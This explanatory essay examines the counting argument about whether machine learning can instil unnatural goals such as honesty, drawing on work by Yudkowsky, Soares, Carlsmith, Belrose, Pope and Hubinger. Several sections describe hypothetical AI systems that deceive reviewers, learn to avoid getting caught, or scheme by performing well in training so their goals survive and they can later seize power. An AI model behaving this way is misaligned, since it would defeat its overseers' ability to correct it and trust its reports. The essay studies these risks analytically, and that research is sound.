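# How natural must a goal be for machine learning to learn it? The counting argument and the replies to it

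## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning builds a system by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of examples. The examples cover a small part of the situations the system will later face, and many rules fit them but give different outputs elsewhere. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, researchers disagree about what this implies for the goals a system can learn. Some hold that training can give a system only "natural" goals, and suspect that "never deceive people" is not one of them. Others reply that systems already learn many things that nobody can define.

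In March 2023, a commenter asked for numbers in the discussion under Nate Soares's essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) on the web forum LessWrong. Soares argues that an AI system deceives its operators because deceiving them would in fact advance its objectives, and a general problem-solver exploits every sort of useful fact. So, he argues, deceptiveness is not a simple property of the system's thoughts, and training against recognisably deceptive thoughts can fail once the system combines individually harmless thoughts into a plan that deceives.

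Below the essay, one reader wrote that "avoid deception" is a less natural category than "invent nanotech", and so a much smaller target for training to hit. Another asked whether anyone had made a quantitative argument for why this kind of naturalness matters. The questioner accepted that avoiding deception might well be harder to train, but asked why it would be so much harder that better data or a suitable bias could not make up the difference, given that humans learn it. The reply was that there are so many possible categories that a feasible amount of data can pick out only a privileged few. The questioner objected that this would rule out machine learning altogether, including systems that write poetry.

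Much in this exchange hangs on what "natural" means, and on what exactly a system has learned when it has learned about deception.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants software that flags deceptive messages. It uses LessWrong's definition of deception, sharing information in a way that intentionally misleads others, but ignores whether the attempt succeeds. The software describes each message by three yes-or-no features: whether it contains a falsehood, whether the sender intends to mislead, and whether it is longer than 100 words. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message.

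A function assigns an output to every input. The functions here label each of the eight kinds "deceptive" or "honest". In this report, a concept is the set of things it includes, so each function corresponds to one concept, the set of kinds it labels deceptive. Each kind can be in or out of the set, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. The target is the concept the company wants training to produce, and it includes exactly the four kinds in which the sender intends to mislead.

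Now suppose the company collects plain lies and plain honest reports, some long and some short, and labels them correctly.

| Kind of message, long or short | Label in the training data | Verdict of "contains a falsehood" | Verdict of "intends to mislead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no intent to mislead | honest | honest | honest |
| False, intent to mislead | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive |
| True, intent to mislead (a half-truth) | none | honest | deceptive |
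| False, no intent to mislead (a mistake) | none | deceptive | honest |

With long and short cases counted separately, the labels settle four kinds and leave four open, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the data perfectly. This is an example of underdetermination, where several functions fit the training data equally well. Adding a million more lies and honest reports would not rule out any of the sixteen. Four of them ignore length ("contains a falsehood", "intends to mislead", "both", "either"). The other twelve classify at least one kind differently depending on length; one, for instance, counts mistakes as deceptive only when they are long. Generalisation is a system's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. Inputs of a kind absent from that data, such as half-truths here, are off-distribution.

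Which of them does the software end up with? That depends on the learner. Take a very simple one, which turns each feature into a number, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and computes

score = f × falsehood + m × intent + l × length + b,

flagging the message if the score is above zero. The four adjustable numbers f, m, l and b are its weights. Its hypothesis space, the set of functions it can represent, contains 104 of the 256 concepts, and 14 of the 16 that fit the data. So the limits of what it can represent do almost nothing to settle the matter.

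Training by gradient descent starts from some initial weights, say all zero. A formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The procedure calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In these data falsehood and intent always occur together, so f and m receive identical steps and stay equal. Length occurs equally often under both labels, and with one example of each labelled kind, l and b stay at zero. A half-truth then scores −f + m = 0, so the learner does not classify it either way.

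Intent is harder to read off a text than falsehood, so the intent feature could instead be a weaker signal, +0.5 or −0.5. Each step in m is then half the size of the step in f, so m stays at half of f. A half-truth scores −f + 0.5 × 0.5f = −0.75f, which is below zero. The trained software has a perfect record on its training data, but it has learned "contains a falsehood", so it passes every half-truth and flags every innocent mistake.

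The labels were the same in both runs. The difference came from the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. The form of the score, the starting weights, the step rule and the encoding of the inputs all contribute to it. The inductive bias can also be written as the learner's prior, the probability it gives each function before it sees any data. Modern neural networks train on the same principle, but they have billions of weights arranged in layers, which makes the hypothesis space far larger and the inductive bias much harder to work out on paper.

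The toy case is easy to fix, because four more labelled examples, one for each open kind, would rule out everything but the target. But whoever writes the labels has to know the sender's intent, and with AI systems that is a serious obstacle. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are writing about testing detectors, but a shortage of trustworthy labels would hamper training on such labels just as much.

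### Three senses of "natural"

In the sense that matters for the 2023 question, a target is natural if a learner singles it out from little data. But people who call a target natural usually have one of three more specific properties in mind.

In one sense, a function is natural if it has a short description. Its description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. In ordinary English, "contains a falsehood" is shorter than "contains a falsehood if brief, intends to mislead if long". But this ranking depends on the language, and would flip in one that had a single word for the second concept and no word for falsehood.

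Theorists limit this freedom by taking descriptions to be programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One such machine can imitate another if it first reads a fixed string of instructions, a prefix P. The shortest description of a function g on machine 1 is therefore at most a constant longer than its shortest description on machine 2:

K₁(g) ≤ K₂(g) + |P|,

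where K stands for description length and |P| for the length of the prefix in bits. How much comfort to take from this is a matter of dispute on LessWrong. A commenter who writes as dxu, in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, holds that physics rules out the machines that would need absurdly long prefixes, and that virtually all of those remaining agree on which goals are natural. Another commenter, keith_wynroe, answers that the bound is only a ceiling, and that two machines can differ by modest prefixes and still induce wildly different priors.

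keith_wynroe is right about the mathematics. If each extra bit halves a function's prior probability, a 100-bit prefix allows the two machines' probabilities for a single function to differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. The probabilities may still agree across physically possible machines, but that is a conjecture about the world and does not follow from the inequality.

"Natural" can also mean probable under a particular learner's prior. In this sense, naturalness depends on both the target and the learner. The message filter shows how this differs from shortness. "Contains a falsehood" and "intends to mislead" are equally short in a language with a word for each, yet the learner with the faint intent signal always learns falsehood. A learner that received intent clearly and falsehood faintly would always learn intent.

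In the remaining sense, naturalness is a property of the world. The best-known advocate of this view in alignment research is John Wentworth, whose research plan the AI safety podcast AXRP covers in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The natural abstraction hypothesis holds, roughly, that the structure of the world marks out certain concepts, so that very different learners studying the same world converge on them. The idea depends on which information about a system affects things far away from it. In a litre of air, nearly all the detail of the molecules' motion averages out before it affects anything across the room, and a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture what is left. Any learner that needs to predict the air's effects from afar has reason to track those quantities. The hypothesis allows that humans also use some concepts other learners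 would not arrive at, and the episode discusses these unnatural abstractions separately.

A concept can have either world structure or shortness without the other. "The number of characters in the message is divisible by seven" takes a line of code to specify, but it predicts nothing else about the message or its sender, so a learner studying correspondence may never have a use for it. Dogs share an anatomy, an ancestry and a repertoire of behaviour, so the fact that something is a dog predicts a great deal more about it, but a definition of "picture of a dog" in terms of pixel values would be immensely long. Neither property determines what a given learner will learn. If fed raw pixels, the weighted-score learner from the example could not represent "dog" with any accuracy, however much data it received, whereas image-recognition networks learn the concept readily.

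Of the three properties, only probability under the learner's prior directly affects what training produces. Shortness matters to the extent that real learners favour short functions, and the structure of the world matters to the extent that they pick it up from their data. Experiments can test whether learners do either. If deception is hard to define in English, that tells us about its description length in English, but it takes a further argument to show that deception is also hard for neural networks to learn.

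### Recognising deception and avoiding it

The message filter only has to classify messages. Suppose the company next trains a system to write them, and wants it never to deceive. This system needs the concept of deception in some form, and it also needs a learned goal, meaning what its behaviour aims at, that leads it to avoid deception. It could learn the concept without the goal, and then use a perfect understanding of deception to choose the half-truths most likely to get past a reviewer.

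In an exchange with dxu, the commenter jacob_cannell made the same separation using AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that combines an ideal predictor with a reward function. All AIXI agents share exactly the same model of the world, but with different reward functions they would make different plans and might well end up killing each other. jacob_cannell was still fairly hopeful about language models, because they learn by imitating human thought as people have written it down, and that writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts. If so, the training that gives a model its concepts may also give it some of the goals, to varying degrees.

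Soares thinks the main difficulty lies in an AI's goals. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness* and suggested that its scenario showed an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed. In his view, the system understands its own workings well enough but does not care to report them, and the hard part is getting it to care.

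Underdetermination also takes a form that better definitions cannot fix. Suppose a reviewer reads the writing system's messages and training penalises whatever the reviewer judges deceptive. The goals "do not deceive" and "do not get caught deceiving" earn the same reward on every message that the reviewer judges correctly. They earn different rewards only when the reviewer misses a deception, and then the reward favours "do not get caught deceiving".

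Reward may also produce something weaker than a goal. Several of the 2023 commenters distinguished a trained flinch, a reflex that interrupts certain thoughts, from a desire that the system would endorse on reflection. One of them gave the example of ice cream, which most people find rewarding to eat, though some embrace the desire for it and others fight it as an unwelcome urge. Similarly, a system that merely flinches from deception might come to treat the flinch as an obstacle to its other aims.

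The naturalness of a goal therefore depends partly on which concepts the system already has. Language models can produce good examples of deception on request, so they have some version of the concept, and the goal "avoid deception" should take few extra bits to specify. But for a system that also has the concept of a reviewer, "avoid deception when the reviewer would notice" takes only slightly more bits, and that small difference has little effect on which goal the system learns when the reward favors the longer one.

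## The case that data cannot single out an unnatural goal

The message filter had three yes-or-no features and 256 possible concepts. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible messages, which squares the number of possible concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, worked out what this growth means for learning in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008).

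### Good days for tennis

Yudkowsky uses an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which a learner has to work out which days are good for tennis. Four attributes describe a day: the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the air (warm or cold), the humidity (normal or high) and the wind (strong or weak). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible kinds of day.

Suppose the learner considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require one value or accept anything. One such rule is "warm air and high humidity, whatever the sky and wind". There are four options for the sky and three for each of the other attributes, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules, and a rule that rejects every day brings the total to 109. The learner sees three labelled days. Two sunny, warm, humid days, one with strong wind and one with weak, were good for tennis, and a rainy, cold, humid day with strong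 wind was not. Only six of the 109 rules fit these labels. All six reject any day that is neither sunny nor warm, so the learner can already classify seven days it has not seen.

The simple form leaves out some sensible rules that fit the data, such as "Play when it is sunny or warm." To avoid such gaps, the designer might let the learner consider every possible concept, meaning every set of days. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 of these, and the three labels reduce them to 2²¹, about 2.1 million. For each of the 21 unseen days, exactly half of the remaining concepts include that day, so the learner cannot classify it until someone labels it.

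According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the subject, n yes-or-no properties give 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) concepts. With 40 properties, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ rules of the simple form. If every labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, 64 examples are enough to leave one. But there are about 1.1 trillion possible examples, and the number of possible concepts, 2^(2⁴⁰), has some 330 billion digits. A learner that gave every concept equal consideration would have to see all of the possible examples. Describing a real object takes much more than 40 yes-or-no answers, which fill only five bytes.

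The figure of 64 depends on well-chosen examples. Random ones would usually do much worse, because most of the simple rules have many conditions and reject nearly every example. A teacher who knew the rule could teach it with 41 examples, one that the rule accepts and 40 variants that each change a single attribute.

Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", and the arithmetic supports this. Singling out one concept among 2^(2⁴⁰) takes 1.1 trillion bits, and the labels supply at most 64 of them. The rest came from the designer's decision to consider only simple rules, which was made before the learner saw any data.

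### What the theorems establish

The tennis example generalises. Suppose there are N possible inputs and a function answers yes or no to each, which gives 2^N functions. Correct labels for m different inputs leave 2^(N−m) of them. Now take any input outside the training set. Every surviving function has a twin that gives the same answers everywhere except on this input, and both twins fit the data. The survivors therefore split exactly in half:

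2^(N−m−1) functions answer yes, and 2^(N−m−1) answer no.

If the learner's prior gives all 2^N functions the same probability, the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 to "yes" on any unseen input, whatever labels it was trained on. Even after training on a thousand lies labeled "deceptive", it would assign a probability of 1/2 to that label for a new lie that differed from the others in at least one recorded detail.

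David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem extends the result to comparisons between learners. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert studied off-training-set error, the error on inputs not in the training data. He showed that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which A has the lower expected error as on which B does. This holds, for instance, when error is measured by counting mistakes.

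The proof is short when the training set is fixed and the labels contain no errors. A and B each produce a function, and the two functions disagree on some of the unseen inputs. For any target on which A does better, flipping the target's answers on those inputs gives a new target that still fits the training data. On those inputs, B is now right wherever A was right before, and vice versa, so every target that favours A has a partner that favours B.

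Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms, holds back part of the data and picks the algorithm that does best on that part. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. By Wolpert's result, the two methods do equally well when averaged over all targets. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea back to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that past experience gives no reason to infer anything about objects beyond it.

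People do learn from experience. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, draws the usual conclusion that learning is possible because not all functions are equally likely, and that a learner needs a bias to exploit this. Wolpert does not regard all algorithms as equal in every respect either. Wolpert (2020), a later review, also discusses "free lunch" theorems, which establish that some algorithms have advantages before any data come in.

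A learner therefore needs a bias, but even with the best possible bias it cannot learn most functions. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, one labelled example takes 41 bits to write down, 40 for the attributes and one for the label. A billion examples take 41 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(41 billion) different training sets of that size. A learner that always responds to the same data in the same way can therefore learn at most that many functions, out of 2^(1.1 trillion). Even if a function counts as learned when the result is right on 99% of inputs, the limit rises only to about 2^(130 billion), which is still a tiny fraction of the total.

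This is the strongest version of the 2023 claim that a feasible amount of data can pick out only a few privileged concepts. It is true of every learner, and the learner's inductive bias determines which concepts those are.

### Similarity and vocabulary

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that a learner cannot do without a special bias by treating each new case like the old cases it most resembles, if resemblance means the number of shared properties and every concept counts as a property. By this measure, an ugly duckling resembles an ordinary duckling as much as two ordinary ducklings resemble each other. In the message filter, any two kinds of message fall together under exactly 64 of the 256 concepts, because a concept that includes both can still include or leave out each of the other six kinds, and 2⁶ = 64. A short lie therefore resembles a long honest report as much as it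 resembles a long lie.

Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), calls the conclusion absurd and considers how to avoid it. One way is to question the assumptions about infinity in the theorem's proof or interpretation. Another is to adopt a sparse conception of properties, on which only some of the sets count as properties. Anyone who takes the sparse view accepts that some concepts are natural and others are not, and must still explain which are natural.

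The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about induction in the mid-twentieth century. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treated grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity and proved a general theorem that covers both.

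*Limitations* has a version without any dates. Take three yes-or-no variables x, y and z, and define three new ones:

- a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true;
- b is true when exactly one of x and y is true;
- c is true when exactly one of y and z is true.

Both vocabularies describe all eight cases completely. In the original, y is a single letter and a is a cumbersome condition, while in the new one a is a single letter and y is "an odd number of a, b and c are true". The algebra gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

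The textbook treats this as a minor concern because languages evolved to be useful and people often choose data formats that make learning work. For example, some learning algorithms work well on images stored as grids of pixels but might fail on the same images in a format designed for gradual downloading. This is a fair answer for images, since engineers can try several formats and keep the one that works, but it is less reassuring for goals, where a failure may not show until the system is in use.

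### From concepts to goals

None of this mathematics is about deception. The reader who made the 2023 claim about a privileged few granted that the mathematics does not show deception to be an unnatural category, but thought it probably was one, because nobody can define it precisely and so much depends on context. When it was suggested that better data or a suitable bias might close the gap, the reader asked where the data and the bias would come from.

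"Invent nanotech" specifies a result but not how to reach it, whereas "avoid deception" rules out a broad class of acts whatever the approach. The reader expected this difference to affect the reward. Developers would reward progress towards nanotech and subtract some reward whenever a crude detector flagged a deceptive-looking thought. The reader found it hard even to picture the reverse, a reward for avoiding deception with a few nanotech detectors added.

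However, far more plans avoid deception than produce nanotech. A system that does nothing deceives nobody, and almost every random sequence of actions also deceives nobody, while hardly any produces nanotech. The claim that "avoid deception" is the smaller target therefore has to mean that, among the goals that earn a high reward in training, few would keep a capable system honest everywhere. Whether that is true depends on which goals the training data fail to rule out, so it can't be judged from the wording of the two instructions.

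The reader also compared learning a concept to drawing a sphere around a shape. Some concepts are compact solids, but deception has long spikes in every direction, so a sphere can enclose most of its volume and still miss the spikes. A language model can produce good examples of deception because every reasonable version of the concept shares the same core. The versions differ at the edges, where a mistake about deception can be dangerous, whereas a mistake about what counts as a poem does no harm.

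Some invented numbers show why the edges might matter. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is deceptive but the system counts it as honest. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random plans has about a 90% chance of finding no such plan. The system then searches a million plans for the one that best serves its other aims, and about 100 of them are deceptions of this kind. If deception helps with those aims, as Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness*, the search will tend to settle on one of the hundred. The spiky shape is only an analogy, though. Nobody in the exchange measured how irregular the boundary of deception is, or compared it with the boundary of a concept that networks learn well.

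More data of the same kind would not fill the gaps. The reader compared ten times as much honesty training to teaching a foreign language by repeating one sentence ten times as often. Humans do learn some honesty, but the reader thought they rely on rough stand-ins supplied by genes, such as empathy and a sense of reciprocity, and that these fail all the time. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could eventually work out what its trainers had meant by "deceptive", but on this view its drives would already have formed around something else.

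People also draw some categories around what they want, which the tennis example doesn't capture. Below Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter who collects vanadium proposed the word "Sparg" for any rock that contains vanadium and is small enough to carry. Size and vanadium content are uncorrelated, so a geologist would have no use for the word. If human values resemble Spargs, a learner that studied only the physical world would never form them. But another commenter pointed out that anyone watching the collector come home would notice that the rocks in the bag were both small and rich in vanadium far more often than expected by chance. The category therefore helps predict what the collector will do, even though it doesn't help predict the properties of rocks. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which helps explain how they could acquire human concepts, even if they don't acquire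 human goals.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an essay in the same tradition, makes a more radical argument. An AI that wants paperclips, and is capable enough to understand its situation, will pursue the highest possible reward during training, because otherwise training would change what it wants and it would get no paperclips afterwards. An AI with any other goal will do the same. Small changes to the goal then make no difference to the reward, so the gradient with respect to the goal is zero, and training improves the system's abilities without steering what it wants. From that point on, even perfect labels would be useless for shaping the goal. But the argument applies only to systems that already have lasting goals and act strategically in training. Also, a zero gradient leaves a goal where it was. To conclude that the goal is random, one must also assume that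 earlier training had made it arbitrary, or that later changes to the system's abilities would shift it randomly.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post, quotes their central claim about goals, that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The reviewer is puzzled at first that anyone could be so confident about something so unpredictable, but then compares it to a lottery, where a ticket holder can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which number will win. But every number in a lottery has the same chance, and nobody has shown that anything similar is true of the goals that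 training could produce.

Much of the book's case rests on a different idea, about which goals are easiest for training to find. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains this using squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to hoard nuts. To store food as part of a plan to survive until spring and pass on its genes, it would need concepts such as winter and mating, and a brain that could connect them. The urge was much easier for natural selection to find. Similarly, sweetness was correlated with nutrition in humans' ancestral environment, and a liking for sweet food was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition and a motive to seek it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the small gap between tasty and nourishing became large once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos.

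Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, gradient descent tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. This claim about inductive bias strengthens the case in one respect. A pure count implies only that the intended goal has many rivals, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training also favours some of those rivals over the intended goal. Their claim also makes the case easier to test, because researchers can study which mechanisms gradient descent finds first.

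They also argue that even if training somehow produced only systems with coherent long-term goals, the target "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" would be "just as consistent with the training data" as "do what's genuinely helpful". The same problem arises with the reviewer who misses some deceptions.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, considers whether an AI with almost the right values would be good enough. Suppose an AI acquired a slight preference for free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count nearly all living things as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty would repeat the same best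 day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and do not expect any of them to happen. They conclude that caring about humans in the right way is "a narrow target".

Such a list shows that many bad versions exist, but not how likely training is to produce each one. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede in the supplement that developers would not have to load every human value into an AI separately, which makes the target larger than the list suggests. Developers could aim for an AI that does what people mean, which only requires a goal that points at humans and at what they are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could manage this in principle, though not with current methods and under competitive pressure. If so, the relevant question is how hard it is to instill that pointer, which may be far easier than writing out everything people care about.

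### Theorems and judgements

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| m labels leave 2^(N−m) of the 2^N functions on N inputs, and these split evenly on every unseen input | Theorem |
| If all functions are equally likely, no learner beats another on unseen inputs | Theorem, but only under that condition |
| Any feasible amount of data can single out only a tiny share of all functions | Theorem, for any learner, when the number of inputs is large |
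| The learner's prior does not favour the intended goal enough to make up for what the data leave open | Judgement about a particular learner and goal |
| The training data lack the cases that would separate the intended goal from its rivals, or label them wrongly | Judgement about particular data, sometimes easy to confirm |
| The intended goal has an irregular boundary that ordinary examples do not trace | Judgement about a particular goal |
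| A near miss would be disastrous | Judgement about what a very capable system would do |

The theorems hold equally for tennis days, emeralds and goals, so they cannot show that honesty is harder to learn than anything else. That conclusion depends on the judgements in the middle of the table, which could differ between "never deceive people" and "care about humans in the right way". The prediction of extinction requires further claims. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critic's analysis of the book, separates the claim that AIs will acquire a tangle of alien drives from the claims that such AIs will most want a world nearly worthless to humans and that they will be in a position to get it. The counting argument bears mainly on the claim about drives. An AI could have quite strange drives and still be safe if it lacked the means to act on them, or if the world it most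 wanted left people room to live well.

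## The case that the counting argument proves too much

In the 2023 exchange under *Deep Deceptiveness*, the questioner objected that the counting argument would rule out all machine learning. The functions that do any task well are a tiny fraction of all functions, yet models learned to write poetry, even though nobody can define it. The questioner concluded that the space of concepts must be more compact than the count implies, or that training moves through it faster.

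### Poetry as a counterexample

The reader who had called deception a small target gave two answers. The first was that developers never had to specify poetry, because they trained models to predict the next piece of text and the ability to write poems came as a by-product. Getting honesty the same way would require a broader task that brings honesty along with it, and the reader expected that task to be just as hard to specify. The second was that mistakes in edge cases are harmless for poetry but dangerous for deception.

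By giving the by-product answer, the reader conceded that a concept can have countless rivals and still be learnable. If predicting text can teach a model what a poem is without a definition or a label, it should also teach the model what deception is, because the same text is full of lies, half-truths and arguments about them. But writing poems is an ability that a model uses when a prompt calls for it, whereas a model has to avoid deception in everything it does. The poetry example is therefore good evidence that training can give a model the concept of deception, but weak evidence that training can give it a lasting aim to avoid deceiving people.

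The answer about harm changes the standard from reaching the target to reaching it precisely enough, and counting functions doesn't measure how close a miss is. So the poetry reply refutes the general claim that training can't reach a target because there are too many alternatives or because nobody can define it. But it doesn't address the narrower worry that a goal could be almost right and still fail in the few places where a capable system would look for an advantage.

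### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

A more developed version of the counting argument concerns one bad outcome, an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls such an AI a schemer and considers whether training might produce one. A schemer understands how its training works and has a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it.

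Like the AI that wanted paperclips, a system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to perform well in training, so that its developers do not change what it wants. The strict version of the argument turns this into a count:

1. Systems that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. Schemers can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So, among the systems that earn a high reward, there are "more" schemers.
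4. So, other things equal, training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith lays out the strict version of the counting argument without endorsing it, and relies more on a "hazy" version. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith grants that this argument is not especially principled.

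Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%. It applies only to a system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. The estimate excludes systems that Carlsmith does not classify as schemers but that still have a goal their developers never intended, such as getting reward for its own sake.

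### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that applies the form of the strict argument to overfitting. A network overfits when it fits its training data but does badly on new inputs. It has to implement a fairly specific function to generalise, but it can overfit by doing almost anything on the inputs it has not seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal, training should select one of them.

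Belrose and Pope put numbers on this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues from 2022, in which a neural network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, which gives

19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 10^(430,100,828)

possible functions. Just writing one of them down as a table would take about 179 megabytes.

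The network trained on 992 problems and generalised to unseen ones. About 10^(430,096,561) functions answer all 992 correctly, but a function drawn at random from this set would get only roughly one unseen problem in 20,000 right. Its chance of getting more than half of the unseen problems right is about 1 in 10^(185,000,000).

The count also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. Belrose and Pope report that, in practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, provided the training settings are scaled to the width. Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data. The weights of these networks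 were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training passed many such networks before reaching one with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares the AI argument to one that creationists use. They count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein (20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, for a chain of 100), observe that hardly any do anything useful, and conclude that nature could not have found a useful one at random. But natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them rather than drawing sequences at random. The comparison is fair about the counting, though it is less reassuring about goals, because evolution only had to find something that worked, such as the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, while developers want a particular goal.

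The parody refutes the step from "there are more of them" to "training will probably find one". It is weaker evidence that training will avoid schemers, because the network was tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. The message filter would have passed a test like that too, even though it had learned the wrong concept. A schemer would behave differently from an honest system mainly in situations that never came up in training, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

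Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues on test sets that look fairly different from the training data, and describe it as showing that training performance predicts test performance. One commenter pointed out that Miller's team seemed to have compared performance on an ordinary test set with performance on an altered one. That comparison supports the idea that good performance survives moderate changes in the inputs, but it doesn't include training performance, and none of the systems had anything to gain by behaving differently later.

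Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising the way humans want, or it would have no economic value. Another commenter objected that the bias has nothing to do with what humans want. Engineers see a model generalise badly, guess which gap in the data caused it, fill the gap and train again, and over the years they have become good at guessing. This better explains why commercial models work, but the process depends on engineers seeing the failure, and they would not see a schemer's failure until it acted.

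### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments in talks, replied below Belrose and Pope's essay that the parody fails because it counts the wrong things. Hubinger argued that one should count programs, giving short ones more weight than long ones.

If a computer reads its program from a tape, and a coin flip sets each bit on the tape, the chance that the tape begins with a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorises the 992 training answers instead has to store about 14.3 bits for each, or some 14,200 bits in all. Its answers to the other 99,999,008 problems can be anything.

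This freedom is what makes the number of overfitting functions so enormous. But a program that gives particular answers to those problems needs extra bits to specify them. With m extra bits there are 2^m such programs, and each is 2^m times less likely, so the two effects cancel:

2^m × 2^−(14,200 + m) = 2^−14,200.

All the memorising programs together have a probability of about 2^−14,200, whereas the addition program has a probability of 2^−1,000. The addition program is therefore about 2^13,200 times more likely, however many ways there are to get the unseen problems wrong. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise.

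Hubinger then applies the same method to scheming. Assume that an honest model and a deceptive one need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so that only their objectives differ. Let the simplest aligned objective take a bits. A deceptive model needs some long-term objective, and specifying that it has one takes l bits. Specifying which one takes another b bits, but for the purpose of earning reward it makes no difference what those bits are. The deceptive objectives together therefore have a probability of

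2^b × 2^−(l + b) = 2^−l,

and they beat the aligned objective whenever l is smaller than a. This can happen even if every single deceptive objective is more complex than the aligned one. With the invented values a = 100, l = 80 and b = 50, the result is as follows.

| Objective | Bits needed for each | How many | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simplest aligned objective | 100 | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
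| One particular deceptive objective | 130 | 1 | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| All deceptive objectives of this form | 130 | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |

Taken together, the deceptive objectives come out about a million times more likely than the aligned one, although the aligned objective is about a billion times more likely than any single one of them. A later commenter gave an informal version of the argument. The string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops after "is", whatever happens to be in memory becomes the goal.

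So the addition example does not discredit every counting argument. Hubinger thinks the absence of overfitting is the reason to worry, since deception might be one of the short, general strategies that a learner prefers. But the calculation compares one aligned objective with a whole family of deceptive ones. Another commenter pointed out that there could also be many objectives that are neither deceptive nor perfectly aligned, such as pursuing things closely correlated with reward, and that some of these might be safe enough in practice. Hubinger agreed that the simple model leaves them out. If such a family took only 75 bits to specify, it would outweigh the deceptive family by a factor of 32. Nobody has measured any of these lengths, and whether l is smaller than a depends on how simple honesty is for a system that already understands people.

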